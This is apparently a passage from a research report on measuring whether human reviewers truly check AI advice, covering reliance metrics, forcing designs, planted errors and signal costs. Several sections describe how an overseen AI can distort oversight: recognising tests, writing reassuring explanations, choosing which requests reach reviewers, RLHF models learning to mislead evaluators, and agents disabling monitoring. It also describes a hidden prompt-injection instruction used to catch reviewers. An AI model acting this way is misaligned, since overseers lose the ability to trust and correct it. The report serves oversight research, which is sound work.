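switching to right advice = cases where she changed to the AI's right answer / cases where she was wrong at first and the AI was right

switching to wrong advice = cases where she changed to the AI's wrong answer / cases where she was right at first and the AI was wrong

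Researchers call the first rate relative AI reliance. They usually report the second the other way round, as the share of right answers a person keeps, and call it relative self-reliance.

Suppose two reviewers, Farah and Gil, each make 200 yes-or-no decisions and at first disagree with the AI on 40 of them.

| | Farah | Gil |
|---|---|---|
| Switched when the AI was right (25 cases) | 20 (80%) | 15 (60%) |
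| Switched when the AI was wrong (15 cases) | 4 (27%) | 9 (60%) |
| Switched overall (40 cases) | 24 (60%) | 24 (60%) |
| Right in the end, of 40 | 31 | 21 |

Farah and Gil changed their answers equally often, but only Farah's changes depended on whether the advice was right. If Gil had followed the AI on all 40 cases, he would have got 25 right, which is more than he did. A reviewer who never switches isn't using the advice well either, because she keeps all her own mistakes.

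The main practical difficulty is the rarity of informative disagreements. If an AI is right 95% of the time, a reviewer is right 90% of the time, and their errors are independent, the reviewer's initial judgement will be right and the AI wrong in only 4.5% of cases. Collecting 50 such cases would take about 1,100 decisions with known answers.

### When the reviewer was already wrong

A reviewer who agrees with a wrong AI may not have deferred to it. *A Clinically Validated Foundation Model for Comprehensive Lung Pathology Interpretation* (2026) describes 120 readings in which an AI showed pathologists a wrong diagnosis. Their final diagnosis matched the AI's in 93 readings (77.5%). In 81 of those 93, the pathologist had also been wrong without the AI, and in only 12 had the pathologist gone from right to wrong.

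The pathologists gave up a right diagnosis in 12 of the 120 readings, but they can have been right without the AI in at most 39 of them. They therefore gave up at least 31% of their right diagnoses. Some of those changes may reflect ordinary inconsistency, since the pathologists made the two diagnoses in different periods of the study.

The choice of denominator also matters in *Stuck on Suggestions* (2026), where medical experts estimated the share of tumour cells in tissue samples. In 67 of 560 estimates made with AI help, they crossed a 25% threshold to agree with the AI. More than half of these switches were wrong (38, against 29 that were correct). The study reports an automation bias rate of about 7%, which is 38 out of 560. That total includes estimates where the AI was right or the expert already agreed with it, so the rate must have been higher among the estimates where an expert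 could have switched to wrong advice.

Switching rates also miss what *When Two Wrongs Don't Make a Right* (2024) calls false confirmation, in which wrong advice supports a wrong first judgement. The record shows no switch, though the reviewer may now be surer of her mistake. An organisation should therefore also score first judgements, using cases with known answers.

### Whether judging first makes people more independent

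Recording a first judgement may also change how people use the advice. In *To Trust or to Think*, Buçinca, Malaya and Gajos (2021) showed 199 crowdworkers pictures of meals and asked them to identify the ingredient highest in carbohydrates and choose a substitute. A simulated AI was right 75% of the time. Some participants saw its suggestion and explanation immediately. Others either had to make their own choice first, had to wait 30 seconds for the suggestion, or had to click to see it. These last three designs are examples of cognitive forcing, which interrupts quick acceptance of advice.

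When the AI picked the wrong ingredient, participants in the three forcing designs followed it 48% of the time, compared with 64% for those who saw its suggestion immediately. The forcing groups found the right ingredient in 27% of these questions, compared with 8% for the group that saw the suggestion immediately. People with no AI found it in 49%, so forcing recovered a little under half of the lost accuracy. The three designs did not differ significantly, and the published comparison pools them, so the result isn't evidence for judging first in particular.

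Participants gave the worst ratings to the designs that reduced over-reliance most. *Accepting AI's Suggestions Is Harder When You Think*, in Communications of the ACM, quotes a researcher who thinks professionals in medicine or law may accept such friction, but expects users of consumer products to abandon a system that demands effort. A developer who can turn off her permission prompts is closer to the consumers.

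In *Who Goes First?*, Fogliato, Chappidi and colleagues (2022) had 19 veterinary radiologists look for 33 possible findings in each of 40 X-rays of dogs. Eleven saw the AI's answers from the start, and eight gave their own before seeing the AI's. On the findings where experts were least likely to disagree, those who judged first were right more often when the AI was wrong (66% against 62%) and slightly less often when it was right (94% against 96%). Judging first seems to have made them less inclined to follow the AI in general, rather than better at spotting its mistakes.

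The eight radiologists also revised only 70 of 10,560 answers, and kept about 95% of the answers that differed from the AI's. The AI was more accurate than they were, so keeping their own answers probably led to some mistakes. The process did not take longer, as might have been expected, and both groups spent an average of about 190 seconds on each X-ray.

Other trials found no clear benefit. In *From Tool to Teammate*, clinicians scored 85% on diagnostic cases when an AI gave its opinion first and 82% when they gave theirs first, a difference that could be due to chance. Clinicians with only conventional resources scored 75%, so the AI was mostly helpful, and the trial is weak evidence of how clinicians would cope with a bad one. *AI Watchdog* (2026) cites a study of 373 people judging psychiatric patients' risk of violence, in which three forcing designs failed to reduce bias from the AI's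 recommendations.

### Heart sounds and a failing AI

Schlicker, Tepohl and colleagues (2026) ran the most direct test of reviewers facing a malfunction, published in *npj Digital Medicine* in November 2026 as *Challenges for human oversight in detecting system malfunctions in AI-assisted medical diagnostics*. They had 30 physicians and 18 final-year medical students classify 40 recorded heart sounds as normal or abnormal with recommendations from an AI. They told everyone that the AI had been 96% accurate in validation, but its recommendations were right for only 90% of the first ten recordings, 60% of the next ten, 50% of the third ten and none of the last ten.

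Half of the physicians saw the AI's recommendation before they heard the recording. The others listened and gave an answer first, then saw the recommendation and could revise. Across both groups, accuracy fell from about 81% in the first block to 58% in the last. Every recommendation in the last block was wrong, so the physicians were right only when they rejected the AI's answer, which they failed to do about four times in ten.

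Giving their own answer first did not help the physicians. In the last block, those who did so were right 52% of the time, compared with 65% for those who saw the AI's answer first. The difference between the groups changed significantly from block to block but was not significant overall. In the last block, the 95% interval for the 12.5-point gap runs from about 2 points in favour of judging first to 27 points against it. The study is therefore stronger evidence that judging first fails to protect people from a failing AI than that it makes their answers worse.

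In the last block, the researchers also paired each sound with a picture of a different recording, as an extra sign that something was wrong. They therefore cannot separate the effect of this mismatch from that of the bad advice.

This may be because physicians doubted themselves before they doubted the AI. Those who judged first became less confident in their unaided answers over the four blocks, although those answers did not become less accurate. Their confidence also fell sooner than their trust in the AI. Schlicker and colleagues tentatively suggest that the 96% figure had given the AI too much authority. Buçinca and colleagues' participants had no such figure, and their AI was wrong at a steady rate. These differences, along with the different tasks and people, may help explain why forcing worked better in that study.

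Even so, the researchers needed the first answers to know that the physicians' own ability was holding up while their final decisions got worse. A hospital could also have used them to detect that the AI was becoming less reliable. Suppose physicians are right 75% of the time by themselves and their errors are independent of the AI's. They will disagree with it on 30% of cases when it is 90% accurate and on 75% when it is always wrong. A hospital that counted disagreements across its staff would notice such a rise quickly. Most of the physicians didn't notice the decline themselves. Only 6 of the 48 mentioned it unprompted, and only 18 reported it when the researchers asked directly about changes in the system.

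### Withholding or changing the recommendation

An organisation that controls what the AI appears to recommend can test more directly whether reviewers judge the case or follow the advice. Hunter, Moulange and colleagues (2024), in *Monitoring Human Dependence On AI Systems With Reliance Drills*, propose exercises that check whether people recognise mistakes in AI advice, and argue that such exercises should become standard practice. The mammogram test that the EDPS describes worked similarly. According to *Source-Dependent Deference in Medical Imaging Agents Under Falsified Findings* (2026), 12 of its 40 cases carried a deliberately wrong suggestion. Inexperienced readers rated 79.7% of cases correctly when the suggestion was right, but only 19.8% when it was wrong. Very experienced readers did better with wrong suggestions, but their accuracy still dropped to 45.5%, compared with 82.3%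 when the suggestion was right.

The test works best if the software picks at random which cases get wrong advice, because those cases might otherwise be harder than the rest. Suppose Farah and Gil each judge 200 closed cases, 100 that should be approved and 100 that should be rejected. In each group, the software recommends approval for a random half and rejection for the other half.

| Share of cases rejected | AI recommends approval | AI recommends rejection |
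|---|---|---|
| Farah, good cases | 6% | 20% |
| Farah, bad cases | 70% | 90% |
| Gil, good cases | 4% | 90% |
| Gil, bad cases | 8% | 94% |

With the recommendation held fixed, Farah rejects bad cases 67 percentage points more often than good ones, on average. Switching the recommendation changes her rejection rate by only 17 points. Gil's rejection rate changes by 4 points with the quality of the case and by 86 with the recommendation. Farah's 17 points are no cause for concern, since a sensible reviewer gives some weight to a reliable AI.

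This difference would not show in ordinary work. With an AI that judges 95% of good cases and 95% of bad cases correctly, Farah would reject 89% of bad cases and 7% of good ones, while Gil would reject 90% and 8%. They would look equally good on detection and false-alarm rates alone, and the organisation would not discover that Gil was copying the AI until the AI started to fail.

Nobody should act on a decision that rests on falsified advice. Using closed cases, as in this example, is safest. In live work, the software can keep a decision from taking effect until the reviewer has seen the AI's real recommendation and had a chance to revise. Withholding advice is safer than falsifying it, because the reviewer just does the job without help. The organisation can then compare how often the reviewer catches bad cases when the AI gives no advice and when it wrongly recommends approval.

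Withholding an AI's uncertain advice may even improve decisions. *Selective Prediction Reduces the Negative Effects of Automation Bias Overall* (2025) tested this with clinicians. On cases the AI got wrong, they were right 63% of the time without its advice, 53% with its advice and 62% when it withheld uncertain advice. However, withholding advice also increased the number of conditions they missed.

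A permission prompt is harder to test this way because the agent's request is itself a recommendation to proceed. A company could instead ask the developer to mark the command as harmless or risky before showing the agent's explanation for running it. Doing this for every prompt would probably lead more people to turn prompts off, so a small random sample is more realistic.

### Pretending to have a first opinion

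If a reviewer knows she can revise her answer, she can enter "approve" as her first judgement every time and wait for the AI's. Scoring the first judgements separately exposes this, because she will be no more likely to reject a bad case than a good one. The organisation should keep these cases in its figures, because dropping them would leave out the least engaged reviewers.

A switching rate can also distort reviewers' behaviour when they know that a manager sees it. In *Barriers to AI Adoption* (2025), workers followed an AI's recommendations less often when a human-resources evaluator could see how much they relied on the AI. The difference was equivalent to overruling 14% of the recommendations that unobserved workers had accepted. Managers who reward a low switching rate may therefore push reviewers to reject good advice.

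### Reasons for approvals as well as rejections

Many organisations ask for written reasons only when a reviewer rejects something. This makes approving the easier choice, as Sterz and colleagues warn, and a reviewer who approves everything without checking never has to give a reason. It also means there are no written reasons to examine when a reviewer misses a bad case, because the reviewer will have approved it.

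Asking for a reason every time would be impractical for frequent decisions. At 20 seconds each, a developer would spend more than five and a half hours giving reasons for 1,000 permission prompts. The software could instead pick 5% of prompts at random before the developer decides, and ask for a reason whichever button she clicks. That would take about 17 minutes per 1,000 prompts.

Some evidence suggests that having to answer for a decision helps. Skitka and colleagues (2000) found less automation bias among students held accountable for their overall performance or the accuracy of their decisions. Being held accountable in this way is more demanding than filling in a text box.

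A useful reason names a fact about the case that would have changed the decision if it had been different. "Looks fine" fits any request, whereas "deletes the build folder, which the next build recreates" fits only a few. An organisation can measure this by giving a colleague the reviewer's written reason and five cases, and asking which case the reason belongs to. If the reasons are boilerplate, the colleague will pick the right case about one time in five.

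Even a specific reason may not be the real one. In a 2005 study, the psychologists Petter Johansson and Lars Hall and their colleagues asked people to choose the more attractive of two faces, then sometimes secretly handed them the photograph they had rejected. Most didn't notice the swap, and many explained why they had preferred that face. A reviewer could likewise click "approve" from habit and then write a sincere, plausible justification. The software can reduce this risk by hiding the case while she writes, so she has to rely on what she noticed before deciding.

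### Explanations that come from the AI

Some systems supply the reasons themselves and leave the reviewer to check them. This generally does not make people better at rejecting wrong advice. In *When Modalities (Dis)Agree* (2026), participants overrode wrong advice 40.0% of the time without explanations and 37.7% with them, a difference that could easily be due to chance. Explanations raised a combined score for following right advice and rejecting wrong advice by 2 to 4 percentage points, but the study warns against concluding that they helped people tell right advice from wrong.

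*Evaluating the Influences of Explanation Style on Human-AI Reliance* (2024) found that people who saw explanations with examples were more likely to switch to the AI's advice when it was correct than people who saw only the features behind the advice. But they were less likely to keep a correct answer of their own than people who saw no explanation. Counting only successful switches would have made the explanations with examples look like a clear improvement.

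Explanations are more useful when they make checking easier. *AI Watchdog* cites five experiments with 731 participants in which explanations reduced over-reliance only when checking the AI's answer took less effort than solving the problem. Pointing reviewers to the line in a medical file that settles the question may therefore help more than a page of reasoning. A separate danger is that an AI can produce explanations that win approval without being accurate.

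Records of what a reviewer consulted are relevant to measuring engagement. In *Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations* (2026), people who used the AI's explanations more said they relied on the AI more, while those who used the underlying evidence more said they relied on the AI less. The relationships were weak, and people who already distrusted the AI may have been more likely to use the evidence.

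### Questions about the case

A comprehension question is quicker to answer and easier to mark than a request for reasons. The developer might have to say which folder a command will delete, or whether a backup exists. Answering should require examining the evidence, not just reading the AI's summary. In *More Isn't Always Better*, participants had to pick out the features that the AI had highlighted, which shows that they read its explanation but not that they examined the profile.

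Questions can also prompt people to think again. Ghosh, Sarkar and colleagues (2026), in *An Experimental Comparison of Cognitive Forcing Functions for Execution Plans*, gave 214 people writing tasks with an AI that produced a plan and a draft. Before reviewing the draft, some answered questions about the assumptions behind the plan, some about what would happen if a step changed, and some about both. The questions about assumptions reduced over-reliance the most, without making the task more demanding. Asking both kinds did not work better. Participants thought the "what if" questions were more helpful, so an employer who chose questions based on reviewers' feedback might choose the less effective kind.

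This result is relevant to coding agents, which also present plans for approval. Asking reviewers about one assumption, such as whether anyone else uses the database that a plan will change, may be more useful than giving them a long checklist. But reviewers will soon answer from habit if the question is always the same.

### Handing the task to another AI

Reviewers used to have to do at least some reading to write reasons or answer comprehension questions, but they can now paste the case into a chatbot and copy its answer. In 2023 Veniamin Veselovsky and two colleagues asked 44 crowdworkers to summarise medical abstracts, and estimated from the text and keystrokes that 33% to 46% had used a language model. In a later study, they found that asking workers not to use one and making it harder to do so, for example by disabling copy and paste, cut use by about half.

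Checks meant to catch inattentive people don't stop an AI. In 2025 the political scientist Sean Westwood built an agent that completed online surveys and passed 99.8% of standard attention checks. It also imitated a person's reading time and mouse movements, and typed its answers letter by letter with mistakes and corrections. On questions that are easy for a machine but hard for most people, the agent answered as a person would. A reviewer could use a similar tool to produce plausible reasons, review times and scrolling.

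Trained experts delegate to AI too, as academic peer review shows. The detection company Pangram estimated that AI had fully written 21% of the reviews for ICLR 2026, a large machine-learning conference. The estimate depends on software that can misclassify text.

In 2026, the organisers of ICML, another large machine-learning conference, got firmer evidence. Some of their reviewers worked under a rule that banned language models. The organisers hid an instruction in each paper's PDF telling any AI that read it to include two particular phrases in the review. They drew the phrases at random from a list of 170,000, so a person was very unlikely to use both by chance. They caught 506 reviewers using AI despite the ban, and rejected 497 papers those reviewers had submitted to the conference.

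This method rarely flags an innocent reviewer, but it misses many guilty ones. It catches a reviewer only if they give the AI the original file, the AI follows the hidden instruction, and they leave the phrases in, so the number caught is a minimum.

### Checks that AI has not yet defeated

How long each check will last is a matter of judgement, but some are clearly weaker than others.

| Check | How a reviewer can defeat it | Likely future |
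|---|---|---|
| Attention checks and written reasons on her own computer | Have an AI answer | Already unreliable |
| Logs of typing and pasting | Retype the AI's text, or use an agent that types like a person | Still catches careless copying, but not for much longer |
| Hidden instructions in the case | Use a screenshot, or a model that ignores or reports hidden text | Weaker each time, now that the method is public |
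| A workstation with no access to other AI | Use a phone | Should last for years if someone supervises the room |
| Questions in person about a case she has just decided | Study the case properly | Should last as long as she has to answer unaided |

Hidden instructions are also risky in ordinary work because attackers use the same technique to hijack AI agents. An organisation that plants such instructions in real files could disrupt its own systems, so it should confine them to test cases.

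Randomly changing recommendations does not reveal delegation either. If Gil gives every case to a second AI and copies its answer, his decisions will depend on the content of the case and hardly on the recommendation on his screen, so he will look as engaged as Farah. Planted errors have the same limit, because they measure how well Gil and the second AI do together.

Some organisations may be content with that, if the combination catches more errors than Gil would alone. It still matters which AI he uses. Ghanem proposes a measure of how far a checker shares the blind spots of the system that produced the work:

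coincident-failure ratio = miss rate on the AI's own errors / miss rate on errors that others planted

If Gil misses 50% of the AI's own errors but only 20% of those that experts wrote, his ratio is 2.5. A high ratio could mean that he is consulting the model that made the errors, or that he read its answer before forming his own. It could also mean that the AI's errors are harder to see. The organisation can find out by having several colleagues judge the same cases at a supervised workstation without AI. If their ratio is also around 2.5, the AI's errors are harder for everyone. If it is close to 1, meaning that they miss both kinds about equally often, Gil is probably not judging the cases himself.

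## When the AI being overseen can influence the result

The AI a reviewer is supposed to check can distort her score, as can her consulting another AI. The AI being checked produces the cases she judges and often writes the explanations that come with them. Its behaviour can make her look more or less careful than she is, even if neither the AI nor its developers intend this.

### Four ways an AI can change a reviewer's score

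The AI affects which cases reach the reviewer. Suppose she catches 90% of an agent's obvious errors and 30% of its subtle ones, and the agent makes 40 obvious and 10 subtle errors a month. She catches 39 of the 50, or 78%. A new version then corrects most of its obvious errors before asking for approval, which leaves 10 of each kind. She now catches 12 of 20, or 60%. Her score falls by 18 points, although she is as careful as before and misses fewer errors (8 instead of 11). An agent that chooses when to ask for approval can have the opposite effect. If it asks only about actions that look strange, she will reject many of them and seem vigilant, while mistakes that look ordinary go ahead without her review.

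The AI usually describes the cases too, and a bad request is much easier to reject when the description is candid than when it is reassuring. In simulations by Lynch, Hughes and colleagues, AI models mislabelled transcripts in ways that would shape later outcomes. Summaries can also mislead because the AI did poor work. In 2026 about 700 OpenAI agents took part in an attack on Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, and outside investigators used other AI agents to help analyse the records. MINT Research's *Agent Risks and Oversight* (2026) reports that these analysis agents repeatedly left out evidence, made errors and expressed too much confidence. Anyone who relied on their summaries could have misjudged the incident, even after reading them carefully.

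The agent's speed affects when and how many requests arrive. Suppose a reviewer catches 17% of dangerous requests among her first 50 each day and 5% of later ones, roughly as Anthropic's paid testers did. If the agent sends 50 requests a day, her detection rate is 17%. If a faster version sends 200, her rate falls to 8%. Faster agents also put more pressure on reviewers to hurry. Pistillo and colleagues quote an Anthropic estimate that Claude sessions spend around 80% of their time waiting for human input.

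The agent's ordinary work also determines whether planted cases stand out. If an update changes the style of the agent's explanations, planted cases written in the old style may become easy to recognise. Reviewers' scores would then rise even if the reviewers were no better at catching real errors.

### What a model learns from approval

Training can produce errors that are hard to see. In reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), a company collects people's judgements of a model's outputs and usually trains a second model, the reward model, to predict those judgements. It then adjusts the original model towards outputs the reward model scores highly. If people approve some wrong answers because they sound convincing, the training rewards sounding convincing as well as being right.

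Wen, Zhong and colleagues (2024), in *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF*, were the first to measure this systematically with real evaluators and ordinary training methods. They trained small models (about seven billion parameters) on two tasks. In one, the model chose between two answers to a question about a long passage and argued for its choice. In the other, it wrote a program to solve a problem.

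For the questions, they tried two reward models. One was trained on people's judgements of similar answers and arguments, and the other on general preferences from Chatbot Arena, a website where users compare chatbots. For the programs, they rewarded passing the two simplest available tests, because a pilot study had shown that evaluators mostly relied on a few simple tests of their own.

Thirty-five experienced readers then had three minutes to judge each answer, and ten students who knew Python had ten minutes to judge each program. They didn't know whether an output came from the model before or after RLHF. RLHF led them to approve more outputs, but barely increased the share of outputs that were correct.

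| Task and reward | Evaluators' error rate, before and after training | Wrong outputs approved, before and after training |
|---|---|---|
| Questions, judgements of similar answers | 42.9% → 58.5% | 41.0% → 65.1% |
| Questions, general preferences | 40.8% → 48.2% | 46.7% → 70.2% |
| Programs, two simplest tests | 31.3% → 45.7% | 29.6% → 47.9% |

In the first row, the evaluators ended up doing worse than chance. In the last row, their detection rate fell from about 70% to 52%.

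Evaluators used the full three minutes on the questions both before and after the model's training. On the programs, they spent slightly longer after training (558 seconds against 540) and wrote slightly more tests. Laziness therefore does not explain the drop, and an employer who tracked review time and activity would have seen no sign of a problem, or even a small improvement. The programs had become harder to read, and wrong ones often passed all the tests that an evaluator wrote. One program passed every test its evaluator tried but only 26.8% of the full set, while the untrained model's program for the same problem passed 58.3%.

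The time limits probably made people easier to mislead. The passages averaged about 5,000 tokens, or roughly 3,750 words, which takes about 15 minutes to read at normal speed. With three minutes, evaluators had to rely heavily on the model's argument. The study shows what can happen when reviewers lack the time to check, which is common in practice, but it doesn't show that people with enough time would do as badly. The models were also much weaker than current ones. Newer models may make fewer errors, but the remaining ones could be harder to spot.

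Later evidence suggests the problem extends beyond these two tasks. In late 2024 Marcus Williams, Micah Carroll and colleagues trained models on feedback from simulated users. Even when only 2% of those users were easy to manipulate, the models learned to manipulate them while behaving normally with everyone else. If this happened with real reviewers, a team's average score would hardly change. In April 2025 OpenAI withdrew an update to GPT-4o because it flattered users too much, and said that training on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings had probably contributed.

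BOOM's *Anthropic Paper Flags ‘Disempowerment’ Risks in Real-World AI Chats* describes a study of 1.5 million conversations with Claude, which found signs that the AI had distorted the user's view of reality in about 1 in 1,300. Users tended to rate conversations more highly when there was a greater risk of the AI undermining their judgement. This suggests that high ratings are a poor guide to whether someone has kept their independence. However, these were ordinary users rather than overseers, and the study did not test what happens when a company trains on their ratings.

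### Experts who followed a coin flip

An agent can also steer people without making an error. Anthropic's *How AI agents shape experts’ judgment calls* (2026) describes the usual assumption that experts who hand work to an agent still make the decisions that matter. *Who’s Aligned to Whom?*, by Herdağdelen, Joren and Tamkin, tested that assumption with 50 practitioners of causal inference, the branch of statistics concerned with cause and effect.

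Each participant worked with Claude Code on data from a fictional farming cooperative. They had to estimate how far an advisory programme raised farms' productivity and then recommend expanding or ending it. As Turner (2026), in *AI advice and expert judgment*, explains, this involved four choices between defensible options:

- measuring crop yield per hectare or yield relative to operating costs
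- comparing farms' results after adjusting for their differences, or comparing how the results changed over time
- assessing all the cooperative's farms or only those in the programme
- counting each farm equally or giving more weight to farms that produced more

A coin flip, unknown to participants, decided which option the agent would favour for each choice and for the final recommendation. KIberblick's *Fachleute folgen dem Agenten, ohne es zu merken* (2026), a German article on the trial, reports that the agent had hidden instructions to argue honestly, not to falsify data, and to change its position if the data clearly contradicted it.

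Participants chose the option the agent favoured in 86% of the four analytical decisions, compared with the 50% expected if its preference had no effect. In 77% of decisions, the agent stated its preference before they took a position, so many probably had no view at first. But even when they had already taken a side and the agent disagreed, 60% switched, which was 53 percentage points more than when it agreed.

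The agent's preference had a smaller effect on the final recommendation (17 percentage points), which could be due to chance. However, in an exploratory analysis, the four earlier coin flips alone predicted 82% of the recommendations, compared with 61% for always guessing the more common one. The agent could therefore influence the conclusion through the steps that led to it, even if its direct advice on the conclusion had little effect.

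Asking the participants would have revealed little of this. More than half rated the recommendation as more their own than the agent's. When they explained their choices, 77% repeated the agent's arguments, sometimes almost word for word, but only 15% mentioned the agent. Written reasons are weak evidence of independent judgement if the AI has already supplied good ones.

Both options were defensible, so the 86% is not a rate of missed errors. The agent may also have helped a great deal. IT之家's *AI悄悄“带偏”专家* (2026), a Chinese news article on the trial, reports that 55% of analyses done without AI had serious flaws, compared with 6% of those done with it. Following an agent on a close decision may be reasonable if it is right about most other things.

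The study's design may also have made the agent's influence unusually strong. The researchers told the agent to take a side, and participants were new to the subject and worked on a single task with synthetic data. Nearly a third had at most two years' experience in analysis, although more experience did not reliably reduce the effect. The researchers registered their analysis plan after the first 17 participants had started.

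Agents without such instructions also have preferences. In a separate check, an agent that the researchers had not told to take sides chose the same five options in 91% of runs. This is a problem for repeat review. Suppose two analysts independently follow their agents 86% of the time on a two-way choice, and both agents favour the same option. The analysts will agree about 76% of the time, compared with 50% if a separate coin flip set each agent's preference. Their manager could mistake the higher agreement for evidence that the choice was sound.

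The trial's method can also measure deference when there is no right answer, and so no error to plant. An organisation can randomise which defensible option an agent recommends on a practice project and measure how much the recommendation changes people's choices. In ordinary work, it could count how often people take a position or ask about alternatives before deciding. People in the trial did neither in 39% of decisions.

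Herdağdelen and colleagues suggest that agents could give the best argument for each option, or ask for the person's view first. Their trial tested neither remedy. In other research, arguments for and against several legal provisions helped people choose the right one when the AI was wrong, but answering first did not protect physicians from a failing AI.

### When a model recognises a test

Planted cases are less reliable if they pass through a model that can tell they are tests. In 2025 researchers at Apollo Research and OpenAI reported that models often mentioned in their written reasoning that they might be under evaluation. Strengthening the models' belief that they were being tested reduced their covert actions, and weakening it increased them. Pistillo and colleagues cite evaluations of 2026 models from OpenAI, Anthropic and Meta as evidence that models increasingly recognise tests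 and adjust their behaviour. Standard alignment tests also failed to distinguish ordinary models from ones that researchers had trained to be misaligned.

A company might test its reviewers by giving an agent a rigged task and waiting for it to make a bad request. If the agent recognises the test, it may behave well, so the reviewer gets no bad request to catch and the test doesn't measure their engagement. The agent may also make the request but explain it more candidly than it would in ordinary work.

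Suppose a reviewer rejects 80% of bad requests when the agent explains them candidly and 40% when its explanation is reassuring. Suppose also that the agent nearly always gives reassuring explanations for its real errors. If it recognises half of the planted cases and explains only those candidly, the reviewer's measured detection rate will be 60%, although she catches only about 40% of real errors. Adding more planted cases would make the estimate more precise but would not correct this bias.

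Nobody has published a measurement of how much human reviewers' scores change when the model recognises a test of those reviewers. The existing evidence is about how models behave when they are being tested themselves. A company can still avoid most of the risk by keeping the model away from the planted case.

### Planting cases with separate software

Software outside the agent can put a planted request on the reviewer's screen without passing it through the agent. Airport X-ray screening and Anthropic's study of paid testers both work this way. The software also has to keep the reviewer's answer from the agent. Otherwise, the agent would receive a refusal of something it had not asked to do.

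Inserting planted flaws separately tests only the last stage of review. The wider test that Pistillo and colleagues propose also sends them through the AI monitors, which might recognise them. If reviewers do much better on flaws that came through the monitors than on those inserted separately, the company should check whether the monitors had picked out the easiest ones or described them more clearly than usual.

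The planted text also has to resemble the agent's current requests. The company should compare the two after every model update, since an update could make older planted cases easier to spot.

### Describing the action from the action itself

The software can work out what a command would do instead of showing the agent's account of it. It might list the files that would change, check for a backup and show who would receive a message. Some of this needs only ordinary code. The software could run a complicated script on a disposable copy of the project and display the differences.

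In the closest test, an experiment by Hossain and colleagues, people rejected more bad requests when the display gave them more facts. It did not compare descriptions written by an agent with those generated by independent software, so that part of the safeguard remains a proposal.

Code can show that a command deletes a folder, but not whether the user would mind. A script may also behave differently on a copy than on the real system. Long transcripts are harder to summarize independently, because only another AI can do it quickly. That second model may leave out important evidence, as the analysis agents did in the Hugging Face investigation. Pistillo and colleagues also warn that monitors may share blind spots with the agents they check. A company can test its summaries by giving some reviewers the summaries and others the full transcripts of the same cases, then comparing their decisions.

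### Sampling outside the AI's control

A company can check for what the agent and its monitors leave out by drawing cases at random from a complete record of activity that no AI has labelled or filtered. The record should come from the systems the agent runs on, because a sample of the agent's own reports would have the same omissions as the reports. In the Hugging Face investigation, major findings emerged only after OpenAI supplied more complete data.

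Random sampling is well established in content moderation, where platforms use it to check human decisions. Its use for AI agents is less developed, and finding rare errors takes large samples. If one action in 1,000 is harmful, a random sample of 50 a week will contain a harmful one about once every 20 weeks. A company can sample some kinds of action more heavily, such as deletions and payments, as long as the recording system, rather than the agent, classifies each action. Sampling cannot detect activity that nobody recorded. Pistillo and colleagues note that OpenAI's agents have launched deployments with monitoring disabled.

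Separate software could also control when cases arrive, by releasing non-urgent ones at a steady rate and in random order. This would stop a burst of activity from filling a reviewer's queue and make scores from different weeks easier to compare. It is only a proposal, and in Yan's study, people who received fewer requests were no better at blocking the bad ones. Delays also make it tempting to let an AI clear the queue. Pistillo and colleagues recommend separately reporting the flags that AI agents resolve without human review, which would at least make such a change visible.

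### Keeping approvals and scores out of training

If approvals are never used in training, the model cannot learn from them which errors people miss. Reviewers' scores on planted errors need even more protection because they show which kinds of error get through, and a model trained on them could learn to make more errors of those kinds.

Wen and colleagues tested part of this idea. When they rewarded a model for correct answers instead of answers people were likely to approve, it became more accurate, and its remaining errors misled people far less often. This is good evidence for rewarding correctness where someone can check it. It does not show how to train a model for work with no agreed right answer, where companies most need people's judgement.

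Excluding approvals completely would be difficult, and developers would lose one way of finding out what users want. A company that discards approvals during training may still use approval rates to choose between two versions of a model, which over many rounds favours the more convincing version. Its reward model may also have been trained on people's approvals years earlier. The company could at least set aside one group of reviewers whose decisions it never uses for training or for choosing models, and compare their detection rate with that of the other reviewers. But if the model has learned to satisfy reviewers in general, both groups will miss the same errors, and the company can discover this only by testing them on cases with independently established answers.

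## Choosing, combining and acting on the signals

The cheapest signals are mostly the easiest to fake. Review software records approval rates and review times at no extra cost, but these mainly identify reviews that could not have been genuine. To learn how many bad cases a reviewer catches, an organisation has to pay someone to determine which cases are bad.

| Signal | What it shows | How a reviewer can fake it | How the AI can distort it | Cost |
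|---|---|---|---|---|
| Approval and override rates | The most bad cases she can have caught | Reject a few harmless cases | Send easier or harder cases | Almost none |
| Review time | That a very fast review was not a real one | Wait before clicking | Write explanations that take longer to read | Almost none |
| Gaze | Where she looked | Look without reading | Draw the eye to harmless details | Equipment, and her privacy |
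| Planted errors | Her detection rate for those kinds of error | Recognise the tests, or ask another AI | Make the tests stand out | Experts' time to write and check cases |
| Repeat review | Whether a second person decides the same way | Guess what the second person will decide | Sway both people the same way | A second review of each sampled case |
| Judgement before the AI's answer | What she thinks unaided, and when she defers | Enter the same first answer every time | Shape the file she reads first | An extra step in each case |
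| Written reasons | What she noticed, if the reason is specific | Paste stock phrases or another AI's text | Supply the reasons she repeats | About 20 seconds each, plus marking |
| Interruptions | That something caught her attention | Stop the agent now and then | Act too fast for her to stop it | Little to log, more to stage as a test |
| Self-report | How careful she thinks she was | Give the answer her employer wants | Leave her feeling in control | A short survey |

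Dissanayake and colleagues recorded several of these signals together in their programming experiment. People spent an average of 10.8 minutes on tasks where they recognised the hidden defect and 5.8 minutes where they missed it. Part of that gap must be time spent fixing the defect, so the gap exaggerates how well time predicts whether someone will notice a defect. Confidence was almost useless as a signal, since in the first round people rated theirs at 4.30 out of 5 when they fixed the defect and 4.12 when they did not.

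Participants' ratings of their own thoroughness were more informative, averaging 4.14 for defects they caught and 3.49 for those they missed. But these ratings were useful only for comparing with the same person's other ratings. People who generally called themselves thorough did not check more than their peers. Differences in gaze shrank or reversed when the researchers compared each person's successes with her own failures, and heart rate and breathing did not distinguish the two. An employer who uses such signals should therefore compare a reviewer with her own past rather than with her colleagues.

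A high override rate is no more reassuring than a low one. American judges often override algorithms that recommend releasing a defendant, and detain the person instead. Ben Green (2021) cites this pattern in *The Flaws of Policies Requiring Human Oversight of Government Algorithms* to argue that people usually make decisions worse when they depart from an algorithm's advice. He treats the Allegheny County call workers, who overrode many wrong scores, as counterevidence.

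### What makes a signal hard to game

It helps if someone other than the reviewer and the AI knows the right answer, because otherwise a reviewer can look good by agreeing with the AI, or by disagreeing with it now and then. A right answer isn't always necessary, though. The trial with the fictional farming cooperative had none, and its coin flips were enough to reveal the agent's influence. An answer key doesn't help if it came from the AI, as when an auditor copies the label that the moderator saw.

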